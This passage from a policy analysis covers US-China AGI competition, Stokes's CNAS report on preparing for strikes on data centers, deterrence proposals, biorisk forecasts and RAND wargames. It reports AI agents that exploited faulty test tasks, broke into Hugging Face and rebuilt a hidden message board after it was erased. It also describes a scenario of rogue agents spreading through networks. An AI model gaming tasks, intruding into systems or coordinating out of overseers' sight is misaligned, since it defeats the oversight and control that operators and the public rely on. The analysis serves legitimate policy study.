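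The two explanations require different repairs. If the test was the main problem, OpenAI can remove the impossible tasks, isolate the agents better and carry on. If the model was the main problem, it will look for shortcuts in other faulty tasks, which are common in offices and military headquarters. A patch would have been enough for the Patriot, but after the July outage OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it had found and erased the message board, and within a day of the tests resuming, agents had found new weaknesses and built another board.

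A direct comparison would require giving the same model only solvable tasks, with the same access and the same safeguards missing, and counting how many agents still broke the rules. Outsiders can't do this with the model that was mainly responsible, because OpenAI has blocked access to it even for its own researchers, but they could try it with GPT-5.6 Sol.

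## What happens if the United States or China reaches AGI first

In *U.S. China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. This recommendation makes sense mainly if the first country to build AGI would gain something the second could not. Stokes's *Superpowers and AGI*, which CNAS published on August 27, 2026, examines that idea. Stokes assumes for the sake of argument that AGI arrives, and relies on what he calls "informed speculation", which draws on the history of the US-China rivalry and on international relations more broadly.

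Stokes divides the future into four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is about to reach it, only one has it, and both have it. The second phase looks the most dangerous, because the country that is behind may believe it has one last chance to act. Stokes warns that the phases could blur together if nobody can tell when AGI has arrived. A government might then plan to stop a breakthrough that had happened months earlier, or attack to prevent one that was still years away.

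### Turning a technical lead into power

Stokes thinks that building AGI would not automatically make either country dominant. The country would have to use it for specific, valuable tasks, and AGI would have to be cost-effective compared with other ways of doing them. He thinks this will sometimes be unworkable. He names five mechanisms through which AGI could change the balance of power, and each has its own obstacles.

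The first is economic growth and productive capacity. An AI system that designs a better battery adds little to the economy until someone builds a factory to make the battery. This step could favor China, which CSET considers ahead of the United States in spreading AI through its society, so the United States could build AGI first and still gain less from it than China.

RAND uses the term "decisive economic advantage" for an early lead in AGI that becomes lasting dominance. To achieve this, a country has to use its AI across the economy and reinvest the gains in better AI, which produces larger gains. An electricity shortage or a public backlash against automation could interrupt this cycle, and the lead might then be temporary.

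The second mechanism is influence over the global information environment. A country would need people abroad to use its AI systems and believe their answers. Cheap Chinese models have already spread widely, and CAISI's tests found Communist Party talking points in some of their answers, but neither fact shows that users change their minds. Price could matter more than quality, so the country with the second-best AI might have more influence. Stokes recommends limiting the reach of authoritarian digital infrastructure and offering other countries alternatives that are compatible with democracy.

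New military capabilities are the third mechanism. AGI might design an excellent drone, but a military would still have to build thousands of them and train people to use them. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that a country could wage cyberwar better than anyone does today and still be far from leaving its enemy defenseless. For example, a military can keep its most important computers disconnected from outside networks, and according to the paper, AGI would have no reliable way around this. An army facing overwhelming firepower can also spread out and hide.

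This argument is persuasive about a quick and complete victory but less so about smaller advantages. Disconnected computers are not perfectly safe, since the Stuxnet worm damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, whose control systems were isolated from the internet. A country could also win a war over Taiwan without completely disarming its enemy.

The fourth mechanism is large-scale misalignment or loss of control, which could weaken a country. The incidents of 2026 suggest that the leader in AI would probably face this danger first. A system with access to important networks could do serious damage without factories or trained troops if its operators could not stop it in time. But this would change the balance between the two countries only if it hurt one more than the other. An agent that spread across the world's computers might weaken both.

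The fifth is the effect on politics. If AGI put millions of people out of work, a government might have to spend its new wealth on calming them, or might lose office before it could use its advantage abroad. Stokes therefore recommends programs to cushion AGI's effects on society. The first country to reach AGI would have the least time to prepare and no other country's example to learn from.

### What China is trying to build

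Stokes uses four "lenses", or interpretations of events in China, to judge whether the country is pursuing AGI. He concludes that its approach is a "messy and still-developing mix" of all four. AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but it is not the guiding goal for AI developers in China that it is in Silicon Valley, and it might never be.

The American Enterprise Institute noted that Xi Jinping called for an "application-oriented approach" to AI at a study session of China's top leaders in April 2025. According to The Wire China, most of the country's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent, and the leadership had not made it a national target. Brookings attributes the different path of Chinese developers partly to Beijing's policy focus.

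The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* argues that Beijing sees no need to choose between AGI and wide adoption and is pursuing both as a single project. CSET also found that China had moved ahead in adoption without de-emphasizing AGI.

Part of the dispute is over the Chinese term for AGI, which ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* explains can also mean general-purpose AI. In 2017, readers of official documents could safely assume the more modest meaning, but ChinaTalk thinks the belief that Beijing wants AI mainly for economic growth has become much harder to defend. China's latest Five-Year Plan, from March 2026, calls for developing general-purpose and industry-specific models in parallel. That fits Stokes's mixed picture, though a government could want general-purpose models without wanting AGI.

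The intentions of Chinese companies are clearer, since several leading ones aim for AGI. One of them could make a breakthrough before Beijing decides what it wants from the technology. American officials would then have to guess how Chinese leaders would use a system those leaders had not planned for.

### Why AGI is harder to monitor than a nuclear program

A nuclear bomb requires enriched uranium or plutonium, and making either takes specialized facilities. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, points out in *DoD & AGI Preparedness* that nuclear weapons also leave radiological signatures. AGI needs computing power, electricity and expertise, which already exist in dozens of places around the world and are becoming more common.

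Satellites can find a large data center and help analysts estimate how much power it uses, but they can't show whether its chips are training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions. Nuclear inspectors can measure how close a country is to a bomb by checking how highly its uranium is enriched. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 percent, while weapons typically use about 90 percent. No comparable measurement exists for AGI, partly because experts disagree about what would count as AGI.

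Stokes recommends a "technically sophisticated way" to track both the inputs to AGI and the performance of frontier systems. Neither would be enough alone. A more efficient training method could produce a breakthrough in a data center that analysts had dismissed as too small. Performance tests work only on models that the testers can use. China's open-weight models make testing easier, but a company close to AGI might not release its model. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on a model that OpenAI had not released, so an outsider who tested only OpenAI's products would have missed that model.

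Human sources might therefore be more useful than satellites, since a large AI company has many employees who know what its systems can do. But employees can be wrong or exaggerate, and AI companies often announce that AGI is near. Intelligence agencies have made serious mistakes even about programs that would have left physical evidence. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq partly because of weapons programs that Iraq turned out not to have.

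### Options for responding to a Chinese breakthrough

American companies are currently ahead by months, but Stokes thinks China could make a "surprise technological breakthrough", perhaps through its progress in robotics. He wants the US government to consider in advance how it would respond, including whether diplomacy, espionage, cyberattacks or military force could work.

| Option | Risk or limit | Preparation |
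|---|---|---|
| Diplomacy | Talks may achieve little. Stokes hoped only that the September 2026 talks would be "constructive". | Open channels with allies and with China, and put AGI on the agenda. |
| Stealing or reverse engineering China's AGI | US intelligence agencies have not been organized to gather technological secrets for decades. | Build this ability before China has AGI. |
| Sabotage, by infiltrators or cyberattack | China might retaliate, though perhaps not on a large scale. | Decide what intelligence would justify it. |
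| Missiles and bombs | This option carries the greatest risk of escalation, including general war. | Decide what intelligence would justify it, which sites to hit and with which weapons. |

Diplomacy with China is the least dangerous option, and it does not depend on timing. Stokes and Remler (2026) argued in May for talks on military AI, partly because the United States would benefit even if the talks failed, since Beijing would look like the obstacle. An agreement to limit AGI would be much harder to reach. Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance* contrasts AGI with technologies such as nuclear fission, whose destructive effects everyone could see. The harms of information technology are less tangible and its uses are more ambiguous, so leaders feel less urgency about controlling it, especially if controls would mean giving up a national advantage.

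If China reached AGI first, the United States might be able to prevent a Chinese monopoly by stealing the model. Stokes thinks China's own alleged history of stealing American intellectual property would justify the theft legally and morally. A stolen model would be useful only with enough chips to run it, which the United States has. However, American spies would have to find the right files and get them out while China was guarding them more closely than ever.

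TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes Stokes's judgment that cyberattacks to sabotage AGI "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". He reasons that states already treat cyberattacks as partly normal and below the threshold of war. Stuxnet supports his view to some extent, because Iran did not go to war over it. But China is far more powerful than Iran. If Chinese leaders shared the belief that would make sabotage worthwhile for Washington, that AGI would decide the rivalry, they might see an attack on it as much more serious than ordinary hacking and be more likely to retaliate.

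Military strikes might also fail, because a trained AI model is a set of files that its developer can copy to other sites. Bombing one data center might leave China with a working copy, whereas Iraq had no copy of the Osirak reactor that Israel bombed in 1981. Strikes would be more effective during training, but the United States would have to act before it knew whether the training would succeed. They would also be more effective if they destroyed so many chips that China could not run the model at useful scale, but that would require a much larger attack on a nuclear-armed country.

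As TechRadar notes, Iran showed that data centers are vulnerable to missiles when it hit Amazon facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in 2026. But neither country has nuclear weapons, so the attacks are not evidence that China would respond to one with restraint.

### What Stokes recommended about military strikes

Many readers learned about the report from claims that CNAS had proposed an attack. OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an AI-written entry in an AI incident database, calls the strikes a "recommendation". *Military strikes on China's data centers?*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, calls talk of using force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism".

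None of the report's nine recommendations calls for strikes, and the executive summary does not mention bombing. The closest recommendation is to "conduct a scenario exercise to test when and how the United States might intervene" to keep China from building AGI. Another is to prepare to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China gets it first.

Azernews' *Former Obama-era official urges US to prepare extreme measures* quotes Stokes as writing in the full text that "data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions". He calls bombing the last and most dangerous option and says it would cross a major threshold in US-China relations. At an online event on September 3, he said that agencies including the Defense Department and the National Security Agency should begin assessing what intelligence they would need to justify such measures.

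Stokes therefore recommended that the government study and prepare for the possible use of force, including strikes before China had AGI, but he did not recommend an attack. The recommendation is his own, not the center's. The South China Morning Post's headline was close to accurate, since it said only that someone had urged the United States to "consider" strikes. In *Quick Luddite Notes*, ludditus reproduced the headline under the comment "Look who wants to start another war!"

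Some of the other coverage was less careful. TechRadar claimed that the report treats AGI as inevitable, although Stokes expressly declined to judge this. It also presented sabotage as something he thinks the United States should do, but the words it quoted refer to "the leading state's AGI systems", which suggests that he was describing what the trailing country might try. Global Times objected to his remark that policymakers should "work backwards from the science to the policy implications", and took it as an admission that he wanted to influence policy from the start. In that remark, he was comparing AGI with nuclear weapons, whose science officials had to understand before they could make policy about them.

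Global Times makes a better argument that the report helps keep a dangerous option politically open. An attack is easier to order when officials have already chosen the targets and the legal justification. Preparation can also make an attack less likely, because an exercise might convince officials that strikes would fail. Chinese leaders can't know which conclusion the Americans will reach, so they may protect their data centers better and hide their progress, which would make monitoring even harder.

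Global Times also described the idea as a "preemptive strike", which usually means an attack on an enemy who is about to attack. Stokes raised the idea of a preventive strike, which would destroy a capability before China had it, even if China had no plan to attack anyone. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, called bombing data centers because of how China might use them in the future "the height of recklessness".

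A rough calculation with made-up figures shows how much a preventive strike would depend on guesses. A president's advisers put the chance that a Chinese company is close to AGI at 40 percent. They think there is a 25 percent chance that AGI would give China a lasting, decisive lead, and a 50 percent chance that strikes would prevent this rather than delay it. Multiplying these figures gives a 5 percent chance that the strikes would prevent Chinese dominance. The United States would risk nuclear war in every case, including the other 95 percent.

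An adviser who was certain of all three would reach a very different conclusion. The middle figure is the hardest to check because no country has ever had AGI.

### Whether being first would be decisive

Kritik Bakis' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* treats the consequences of reaching AGI first as dependent on two uncertainties. One is whether AI progress leads to superintelligence or to "bounded and jagged" intelligence, which is impressive at mathematics or coding but weaker in judgment or some physical work. The other is how easily a rival can catch up by copying ideas or stealing models. If progress leads to superintelligence, even a narrow lead could be decisive. If AI remains jagged, governments have a stronger case for spending on wide adoption and a weaker one for an enormous effort to be first.

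Jagged progress also makes a single threshold less likely to matter. A system might surpass the best human hackers years before it could manage a factory, and manage a factory before it could persuade foreign voters, so each of Stokes's mechanisms could begin at a different time. The threshold for AGI, which concerns performance across many tasks, might not coincide with any of them. If the United States planned to act just before China reached AGI, it could be too late to prevent a dangerous cyber weapon and too early to address the economic effects.

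The main argument against treating AGI as a finish line is that AI progress is gradual, which is consistent with *AI as Normal Technology*. But gradual progress can still produce a decisive lead if it is fast enough. If AI systems do most of the work of building better AI systems, a country with a slight lead could get far ahead of its rival within a year.

In a simple model of the disagreement, one country reaches AGI seven months before the other, and AGI triples the speed of each country's AI research. Over those seven months, the leader makes progress that would have taken 21 months at the old pace, while the follower makes only seven months' worth and reaches AGI. The leader's advantage grows from seven months' worth of progress to 21, then stays there because both countries now move at the same speed.

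If the follower goes through the same stages at the same speed, it stays seven months behind in calendar time, even if progress keeps accelerating. The leader can gain lasting dominance only if it uses those seven months to slow the follower down or speed itself up. It might buy up the world's supply of chips, win a war, or sabotage its rival's data centers. The model leaves out theft and copying, which would help the follower.

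A lead of several months is realistic, given Remler's estimate of the current gap. Its effect would depend on how quickly the leader could use it. Factories and armies usually take years to build, but software can spread in days, so a cyberattack is the most plausible way for a short lead to have lasting consequences. Even that would require the rival's defenses to fail on a scale nobody has seen.

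A commentary that CNAS (2025) posted in December recommended humility in debates over AGI, because nobody knows whether AGI is possible or how it would affect humanity. That is good advice for anyone estimating the odds of a decisive lead, but governments must make decisions despite the uncertainty, and they may act on the possibility of one even if they think it unlikely.

### Deterrence and resilience

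In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang argue that the threat of attack could keep the peace. They write about superintelligence, a system that exceeds human abilities in every strategically important domain, which is a much higher threshold than AGI. They expect great powers to fear for their survival if a rival is about to build one alone. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, by Delaney, summarizes their argument: countries would therefore use cyberattacks on data centers, or even strikes on the computing and energy infrastructure needed for training, to stop one another from racing to superintelligence.

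Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If each country knows that the other will sabotage any attempt at superintelligence, neither has a reason to try. Stokes discusses many of the same weapons, but he considers what the United States might do to keep China from getting AGI first. In Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's proposal, China could also threaten American data centers for the same reason.

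American companies are ahead, so they are more likely to approach superintelligence first. If an approaching breakthrough justifies an attack, China would probably have that justification before the United States does. An American official who accepts the argument for striking Chinese data centers therefore has to explain why China should not strike American ones, a question TechRadar also raised.

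People who favor a race because they expect a decisive military advantage have a similar problem. The greater the advantage one country expects, the more reason the other has to attack before that country gets it. Fear of American retaliation might deter China, but Chinese leaders who expected permanent defeat would have less to lose, so American officials would be relying on that fear when those leaders were most desperate.

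Deterrence would also require both governments to recognize the forbidden activity. During the Cold War, a country could usually identify a nuclear explosion, but a training run for a new superintelligence could look much like one for an ordinary commercial model. A government might therefore attack over a harmless model or miss a dangerous one. The victim of a cyberattack might also mistake it for a technical fault and try the training run again. The attacker would have to take credit to deter the next attempt, which would make it harder for the victim to avoid retaliating.

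*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* criticizes an earlier step in the argument. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang compare a country with superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs, but the critique says they do not explain precisely how AI would upset the balance of power. They rely mostly on the claim that AI helps attackers more than defenders, which remains unsettled.

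In RAND's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) warn that an all-out race, driven by the expectation that the winner would gain an overwhelming advantage, would itself endanger the United States. They want to deter conflict by making the AI ecosystem more resilient, without slowing American progress. The term "rideout" comes from nuclear strategy, in which a country that can "ride out" a first strike and still retaliate has less reason to strike first.

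The two proposals conflict, because deterrence by sabotage works only if data centers are easy to damage, and resilience makes sabotage less useful. One advantage of resilience is that a country can start building it without knowing how close its rival is to AGI. It would also be worthwhile even if AGI never arrived, since data centers and power grids already need protection from criminals and hostile states. But it would do less to reassure a country that feared its rival's AGI more than an attack on its own data centers, because a well-protected Chinese data center, for example, would be harder for the United States to sabotage.

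The scenario exercise that Stokes recommends could test some of these claims. One group of officials could play a United States that has fallen behind, and another could play a China that sees an American company approaching AGI. Both groups would have equally doubtful intelligence. If the Americans chose to strike in the first game but expected China to hold back in the second, they would have to explain the difference.

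## How CNAS judges which crises are plausible

Stokes assumed AGI from the start, so he did not have to argue that it was likely. Most other CNAS authors want officials to prepare for a particular danger, so they have to show that it deserves attention. They share no formal method, but they repeatedly give the same four reasons: something similar has already happened, the necessary technology exists or is close, the government already treats the threat as a priority, or experts are worried about it.

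### Reasons to take a crisis seriously

The anthrax letters of 2001 are an example of precedent. Soon after the September 11 attacks, someone mailed anthrax spores to American lawmakers and news organizations. CNAS notes that the attack could have been considerably worse if the sender had found a better way to spread the spores. The letters show that a person who has anthrax may use it on civilians, but they are weaker evidence about AI. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at an Army biodefense laboratory, who died before he could stand trial. If the FBI is right, he already had the expertise that a chatbot might give a novice. CNAS's deadlier version of the attack is also hypothetical, so the precedent covers only part of the danger.

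The second reason, nearness, supports the warning that chatbots might soon help terrorists make a biological weapon. The studies CNAS cited include one from 2023 by Soice and colleagues, who concluded that language models would make pandemic pathogens "widely accessible", even to people with little laboratory training. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) explains that later researchers compared the help people got from language models with what they could find on the internet. RAND recruited 45 people and gave some groups a language model and internet access, and others only internet access. The groups with AI did not write significantly better attack plans. Nearness can show that one obstacle is shrinking, but not that this obstacle had been stopping attackers.

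Drexel and Withers argued in the primer that many AI catastrophes would be variants of dangers the US government already treats as high priorities, such as nuclear escalation, biological attacks and financial meltdowns. The resemblance is good evidence that the harm would be serious and that some agency is already responsible for preventing it, but it is no evidence that AI makes the harm more likely. Treating an AI crisis as a familiar threat can also lead to the wrong response. The break-in at Hugging Face looked like an ordinary cyberattack, but no government or criminal had ordered it, so there was nobody to deter or arrest.

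CNAS also consults experts at events, such as its 2024 panel with government officials, and through reviews of drafts. Egan and colleagues thank twelve people, including Scharre, for comments on *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*. Such reviews can catch errors, but readers don't learn which claims the reviewers disputed. The public can't check some expert evidence. For example, Jeff Alstott, a former National Security Council official, said in 2023 that classified records contained "fairly recent close-ish calls" in which nonstate groups tried to use biological weapons on a large scale.

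A survey is a more structured way to consult experts. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports that most of the national security professionals it surveyed put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate in pursuit of global AI leadership. This compares their estimate of the risk with their own tolerance for it, so someone who tolerates almost no risk could give that answer while thinking a catastrophe very unlikely.

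### Probabilities, dates and ways to be wrong

Neither *Off Target* nor *Tipping the Scales* estimates the probability of a crisis, and the executive summaries of the two 2024 reports give no figures. Drexel and Withers make only rough comparisons, such as that an AI catastrophe has an "outsized likelihood" of starting in China. This could mean that 30 percent of such catastrophes would start there, or 90 percent. Even if the next one started in California, they could still say that China's risk was outsized for the amount of AI it uses.

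CNAS also gives few dates. Drexel and Withers wrote that some catastrophic risks might come "soon" and that states were unlikely to launch large biological attacks "in the near term", without saying when either period ends. The clearest time frame in their biological report comes from Amodei.

The report's list of four biological capabilities to monitor is the closest it comes to a test. It also suggests that the government consider licensing some biological design tools if potentially catastrophic capabilities begin to appear. Making licensing depend on evidence is useful, but the report's summary does not specify how capable a design tool would have to be before licensing began, or how many years without progress would show that the worry was exaggerated.

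### Detailed chains and convenient analogies

People often find a detailed story more believable than a vague one, although every added detail makes it less likely. This mistake is called the conjunction fallacy. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations the next year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would suspend relations. The second group gave higher estimates, even though relations could also break down without an invasion.

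CNAS's pathways are open to the same mistake. In one hypothetical pathway, a military buys a flawed AI system, its tests miss the flaw, a crisis exposes it, the system fires on a foreign ship, and the other country retaliates. This illustration assumes that each step has an 80 percent chance once the earlier ones have happened.

| Steps completed | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
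| 2 | 64% |
| 3 | 51% |
| 4 | 41% |
| 5 | 33% |

The result is very sensitive to the guesses. If each step has a 90 percent chance of happening, the whole chain has a 59 percent chance, but at 70 percent per step it has only a 17 percent chance. An expert who is slightly too confident about every step could therefore greatly overestimate the chance of the war.

Skeptics can misuse the same arithmetic. If they divide the pathway into 20 steps and give each an 80 percent chance, the combined probability drops to about 1 percent, even though the danger hasn't changed. The steps may not be independent. For instance, a military that rushes its tests will probably also rush its officers' training, so later failures become more likely once the first has happened.

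Analogies pose a different problem because an author can choose them after reaching a conclusion. CNAS researchers have used Chernobyl to support two different arguments. Drexel and Kelley use it to show how a secretive government can cause and mishandle a disaster. Egan and colleagues pair it with the 1979 Three Mile Island accident in Pennsylvania to argue that an AI disaster could turn the public against the technology and hold back American progress for decades. Both arguments may be right, but someone who started with the history of nuclear power would also have to explain why France kept building reactors through the 1980s.

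A fairer method is to choose the cases before looking at how they turned out. To test the argument about public backlash, a researcher could list every major technology that had a deadly accident in its early decades and count how many lost public support for ten years or more. Passenger aircraft would be on the list and would count against the argument.

For bioterrorism, GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* partly addresses both problems. It combines case studies, a forecasting survey, expert interviews and, where history offers no precedent, comparisons with other fields. These supply the inputs to a six-parameter model that divides an attack into stages and converts the results of AI capability tests into an annual risk. The inputs are still partly guesses, but a critic who thinks one is too high can change it and see how much the estimated risk changes.

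### Preparing without a forecast

CNAS gives no probabilities, but it makes a good case for planning without them. Egan and colleagues argue that the first rules for a fast-moving technology will have to rely on projections, because robust evidence arrives too late. Effective safeguards take time to develop, so a government that waits for a threat to appear may have none ready. Egan and colleagues reject policies based only on speculative fears, but think a credible danger is enough to justify contingency plans and practice.

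This reply is convincing for cheap measures. If a crisis would cost $100 billion, a $10 million plan is worth writing as long as it reduces the chance of the crisis by more than one in 10,000, and officials don't need a precise forecast to believe that it might. But a $10 billion program against the same crisis would have to reduce the chance by more than ten percentage points, which is possible if the original risk was 40 percent but not if it was 2 percent. The reply is weaker still for measures that are dangerous in themselves, such as the strikes on data centers that Stokes wants officials to study.

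It also does not help officials choose between threats. There are far more credible disasters than any government can prepare for, and a department with money for two plans needs some idea of which are more likely. Even a rough estimate that is wrong by a factor of three could be enough to rank them.

### A forecast of AI-enabled epidemics

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarizes a 2025 attempt to produce such estimates for language models. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, to estimate the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then repeated the estimate for 13 scenarios, in each of which AI had reached a particular level of ability.

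The median expert put the ordinary risk at 0.3 percent a year, and at 1.5 percent if AI could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures how well someone can troubleshoot experiments. Over ten years, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be about 3 percent in the first case and 14 percent in the second.

The study also covered safeguards. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the median expert expected an annual risk of 1.25 percent. That estimate fell back to 0.4 percent if AI companies guarded against jailbreaks (tricks for getting around a model's restrictions) and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. CNAS had also recommended stronger screening, but a forecast like this gives officials an idea of how much risk it might remove.

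Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. The experts had estimated that the risk would be 1.5 percent once AI reached that level, but most of them were imagining a situation years away. They might have answered differently after seeing how a real model with those scores behaved.

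A later survey gives that doubt some support. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists to predict the results of the laboratory trial with 153 novices and to estimate the risk of a large outbreak in 2028. The median estimate of that risk was again 0.3 percent, even though o3 had passed the virology test months earlier. The comparison is only rough, because the surveys had different participants and the second used a broader definition that included outbreaks causing $1 trillion in damage.

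The forecasts of the trial were much too high, especially for people with AI.

| Novices who complete all three main tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, all participants | 12% | 27% |
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Virologists did worst, although there were only 17 of them and Parry and colleagues caution that the differences between groups are uncertain. They may have done worst because people who have done laboratory work for years forget how hard it is for a beginner. Knowing a subject well does not guarantee good predictions about it, which is a reason to be careful with the expert consultation that CNAS relies on.

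Forecasters in one study expected AI to pass the virology test much later than it did, while those in the other expected AI to help novices much more than it did. CNAS's argument from nearness has a similar weakness, because even an accurate assessment of what a model can do may not predict what people will do with it.

After learning the results, 65 of the participants answered again. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median across all 65 fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. They also predicted that 7 percent of the AI group would complete the tasks if researchers repeated the trial with newer models in 2026, which a new trial could test within months.

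The outbreak forecast is much harder to check, because a 2028 without a large outbreak would fit an estimate of 0.3 percent or 1.5 percent almost equally well. At first, a quarter of the participants put the risk at 0.005 percent or less, and another quarter put it at 1 percent or more, which is at least 200 times higher. An official who saw only the median would not know about this disagreement. Still, because the forecasters had to give numbers, others could examine how far they disagreed, which would be harder if they had used words like "outsized" and "soon".

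### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND uses crisis exercises to study how officials might respond to a danger whose probability nobody knows. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise called Robot Insurgency, part of the "Day After AGI" series. RAND ran it four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. Each session takes two hours, and the players act as the president's senior national security advisers.

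In the first turn, a huge cyberattack hits self-driving cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. The players have to recommend a response. In the second turn, set a week later, they learn that AI agents launched the attack by themselves. The agents are now spreading through computer systems worldwide and taking over factories, and their motives are unknown.

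The players' advice depended mainly on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prepare for Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If an AI had escaped control, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. The United States could not easily mobilize against China while cooperating closely with it, so a wrong guess in the first turn could ruin the response in the second.

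Players in every session therefore suggested spending more on ways to trace AI-enabled attacks quickly. They also looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating infected data centers and strengthening defenses for power and water systems. They wanted secure communications and backup systems too. Their ideas for attacking the rogue agents ranged from cutting off a single data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which damage electronics over a wide area. In two sessions, they argued about whether civilians should destroy dangerous machines themselves.

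An exercise like this can reveal a problem that a written pathway might not show, because the players have to make decisions before they know what caused the crisis. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face was also hard to trace, and OpenAI took days to connect it to its own agents. But the exercise cannot show that a robot insurgency is likely, because RAND wrote the insurgency into the script. Smith and colleagues say they chose to emphasize loss of control because its possible consequences are so large.

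The results also depend on who plays. All the players in the fourth session were current or former US officials, compared with one of the twelve in the third. RAND also changed the scenario slightly between sessions, so differences between the groups' decisions may not come only from the players. RAND designed the exercise to find out what capabilities players wanted, so it is not surprising that it produced a long list of them.

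In another exercise in the series, players' choices depended heavily on their existing beliefs. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in a separate *Infinite Potential* report, describe six sessions in which China launches a $200 billion program to build AGI within a year, and an American company then claims to have built it. Players who thought the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage favored aggressive action, while those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China. The game showed officials what they would need to find out before choosing, but it could not establish which belief was correct.

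### CNAS's own wargames

CNAS has a Gaming Lab and long experience with this kind of work. *Bad Blood* (2023) describes a game about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan that CNAS ran on April 19, 2023, for the House committee on competition with China. Members of Congress played the president's advisers, and two CNAS experts played China's leaders. The game was set in 2027, but CNAS stressed that its choice of year did not reflect a belief that China was preparing to attack then.

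The players had time for only two moves, which covered the first six days of the war. The American side ran out of long-range anti-ship missiles in three days. By the end neither side could declare victory, and CNAS used a model to estimate that China had lost more than 150 aircraft and the United States more than 90.

CNAS told the committee that such exercises are "not intended to be predictive" and that it had run this one only once. It therefore emphasized findings that other exercises and research supported, such as the missile shortage, and treated its findings on economic warfare as preliminary. In many of its AI reports, CNAS applies a looser standard to historical analogies, which may rest on a single case.

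CNAS does not appear to have published a comparable wargame about a frontier AI crisis, though it may have run one privately. RAND and the Institute for Security and Technology have both published such wargames. The institute's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes a simulation in which players had to interpret unclear intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI company while signs of foreign interference and a Chinese AGI began to appear.

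An AI crisis would be harder for CNAS to model than a war over Taiwan. CNAS analysts can count missiles and estimate how many would hit a ship, but nobody has comparable figures for how quickly a swarm of AI agents would spread or how many power companies could stop it. The designers of an AI wargame would have to invent more of the outcome, so players might learn more about the designers' assumptions than about AI.

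They could reduce this problem by running the same crisis many times and changing one thing. Smith and colleagues suggest giving players in future sessions some of the capabilities earlier players asked for, such as a quick way to trace the attack. CNAS could test its own proposals this way by giving incident reports from AI companies to one group and not the other. If both groups made the same mistakes, officials would have reason to doubt that the reports were worth collecting.

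## From crisis scenarios to proposals for US preparedness

Since 2024, CNAS researchers have mostly asked the US government to find out what the most capable AI systems can do and to decide before a crisis who will respond to it. They first proposed studies, tests and plans. By July 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, the researchers wanted a law requiring companies to report serious incidents.

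### The primer's five recommendations

Drexel and Withers made five recommendations in CNAS's 2024 primer:

- Companies, officials and journalists should stop using "catastrophic" and "existential" as if they meant the same thing.
- The departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security, among others, should study the risks of using AI in fields such as finance, biosecurity and nuclear command.
- Policymakers should support better tests of what general-purpose models can do.
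- The government should plan for AI catastrophes that begin abroad and make the country more resilient to them.
- The United States and its allies should agree on international measures to limit catastrophes.

None of these would have forced a company to do anything. That fit the primer's judgment that AI had not yet significantly changed catastrophic risk, but a new administration can easily drop studies that no law requires. Drexel and Withers wanted the departments to build on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump rescinded seven months after the primer came out.

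### The Chernobyl argument

The primer also briefly mentioned that an AI disaster might turn the public against the technology. This became a main argument under Trump, whose administration wanted faster AI development and distrusted rules that might slow it. Janet Egan and Cole Salvador developed the argument in CNAS's *The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment* (2025). They warned that dismantling the US AI Safety Institute (later CAISI), as the administration was reportedly planning to do, would endanger AI progress as well as safety.

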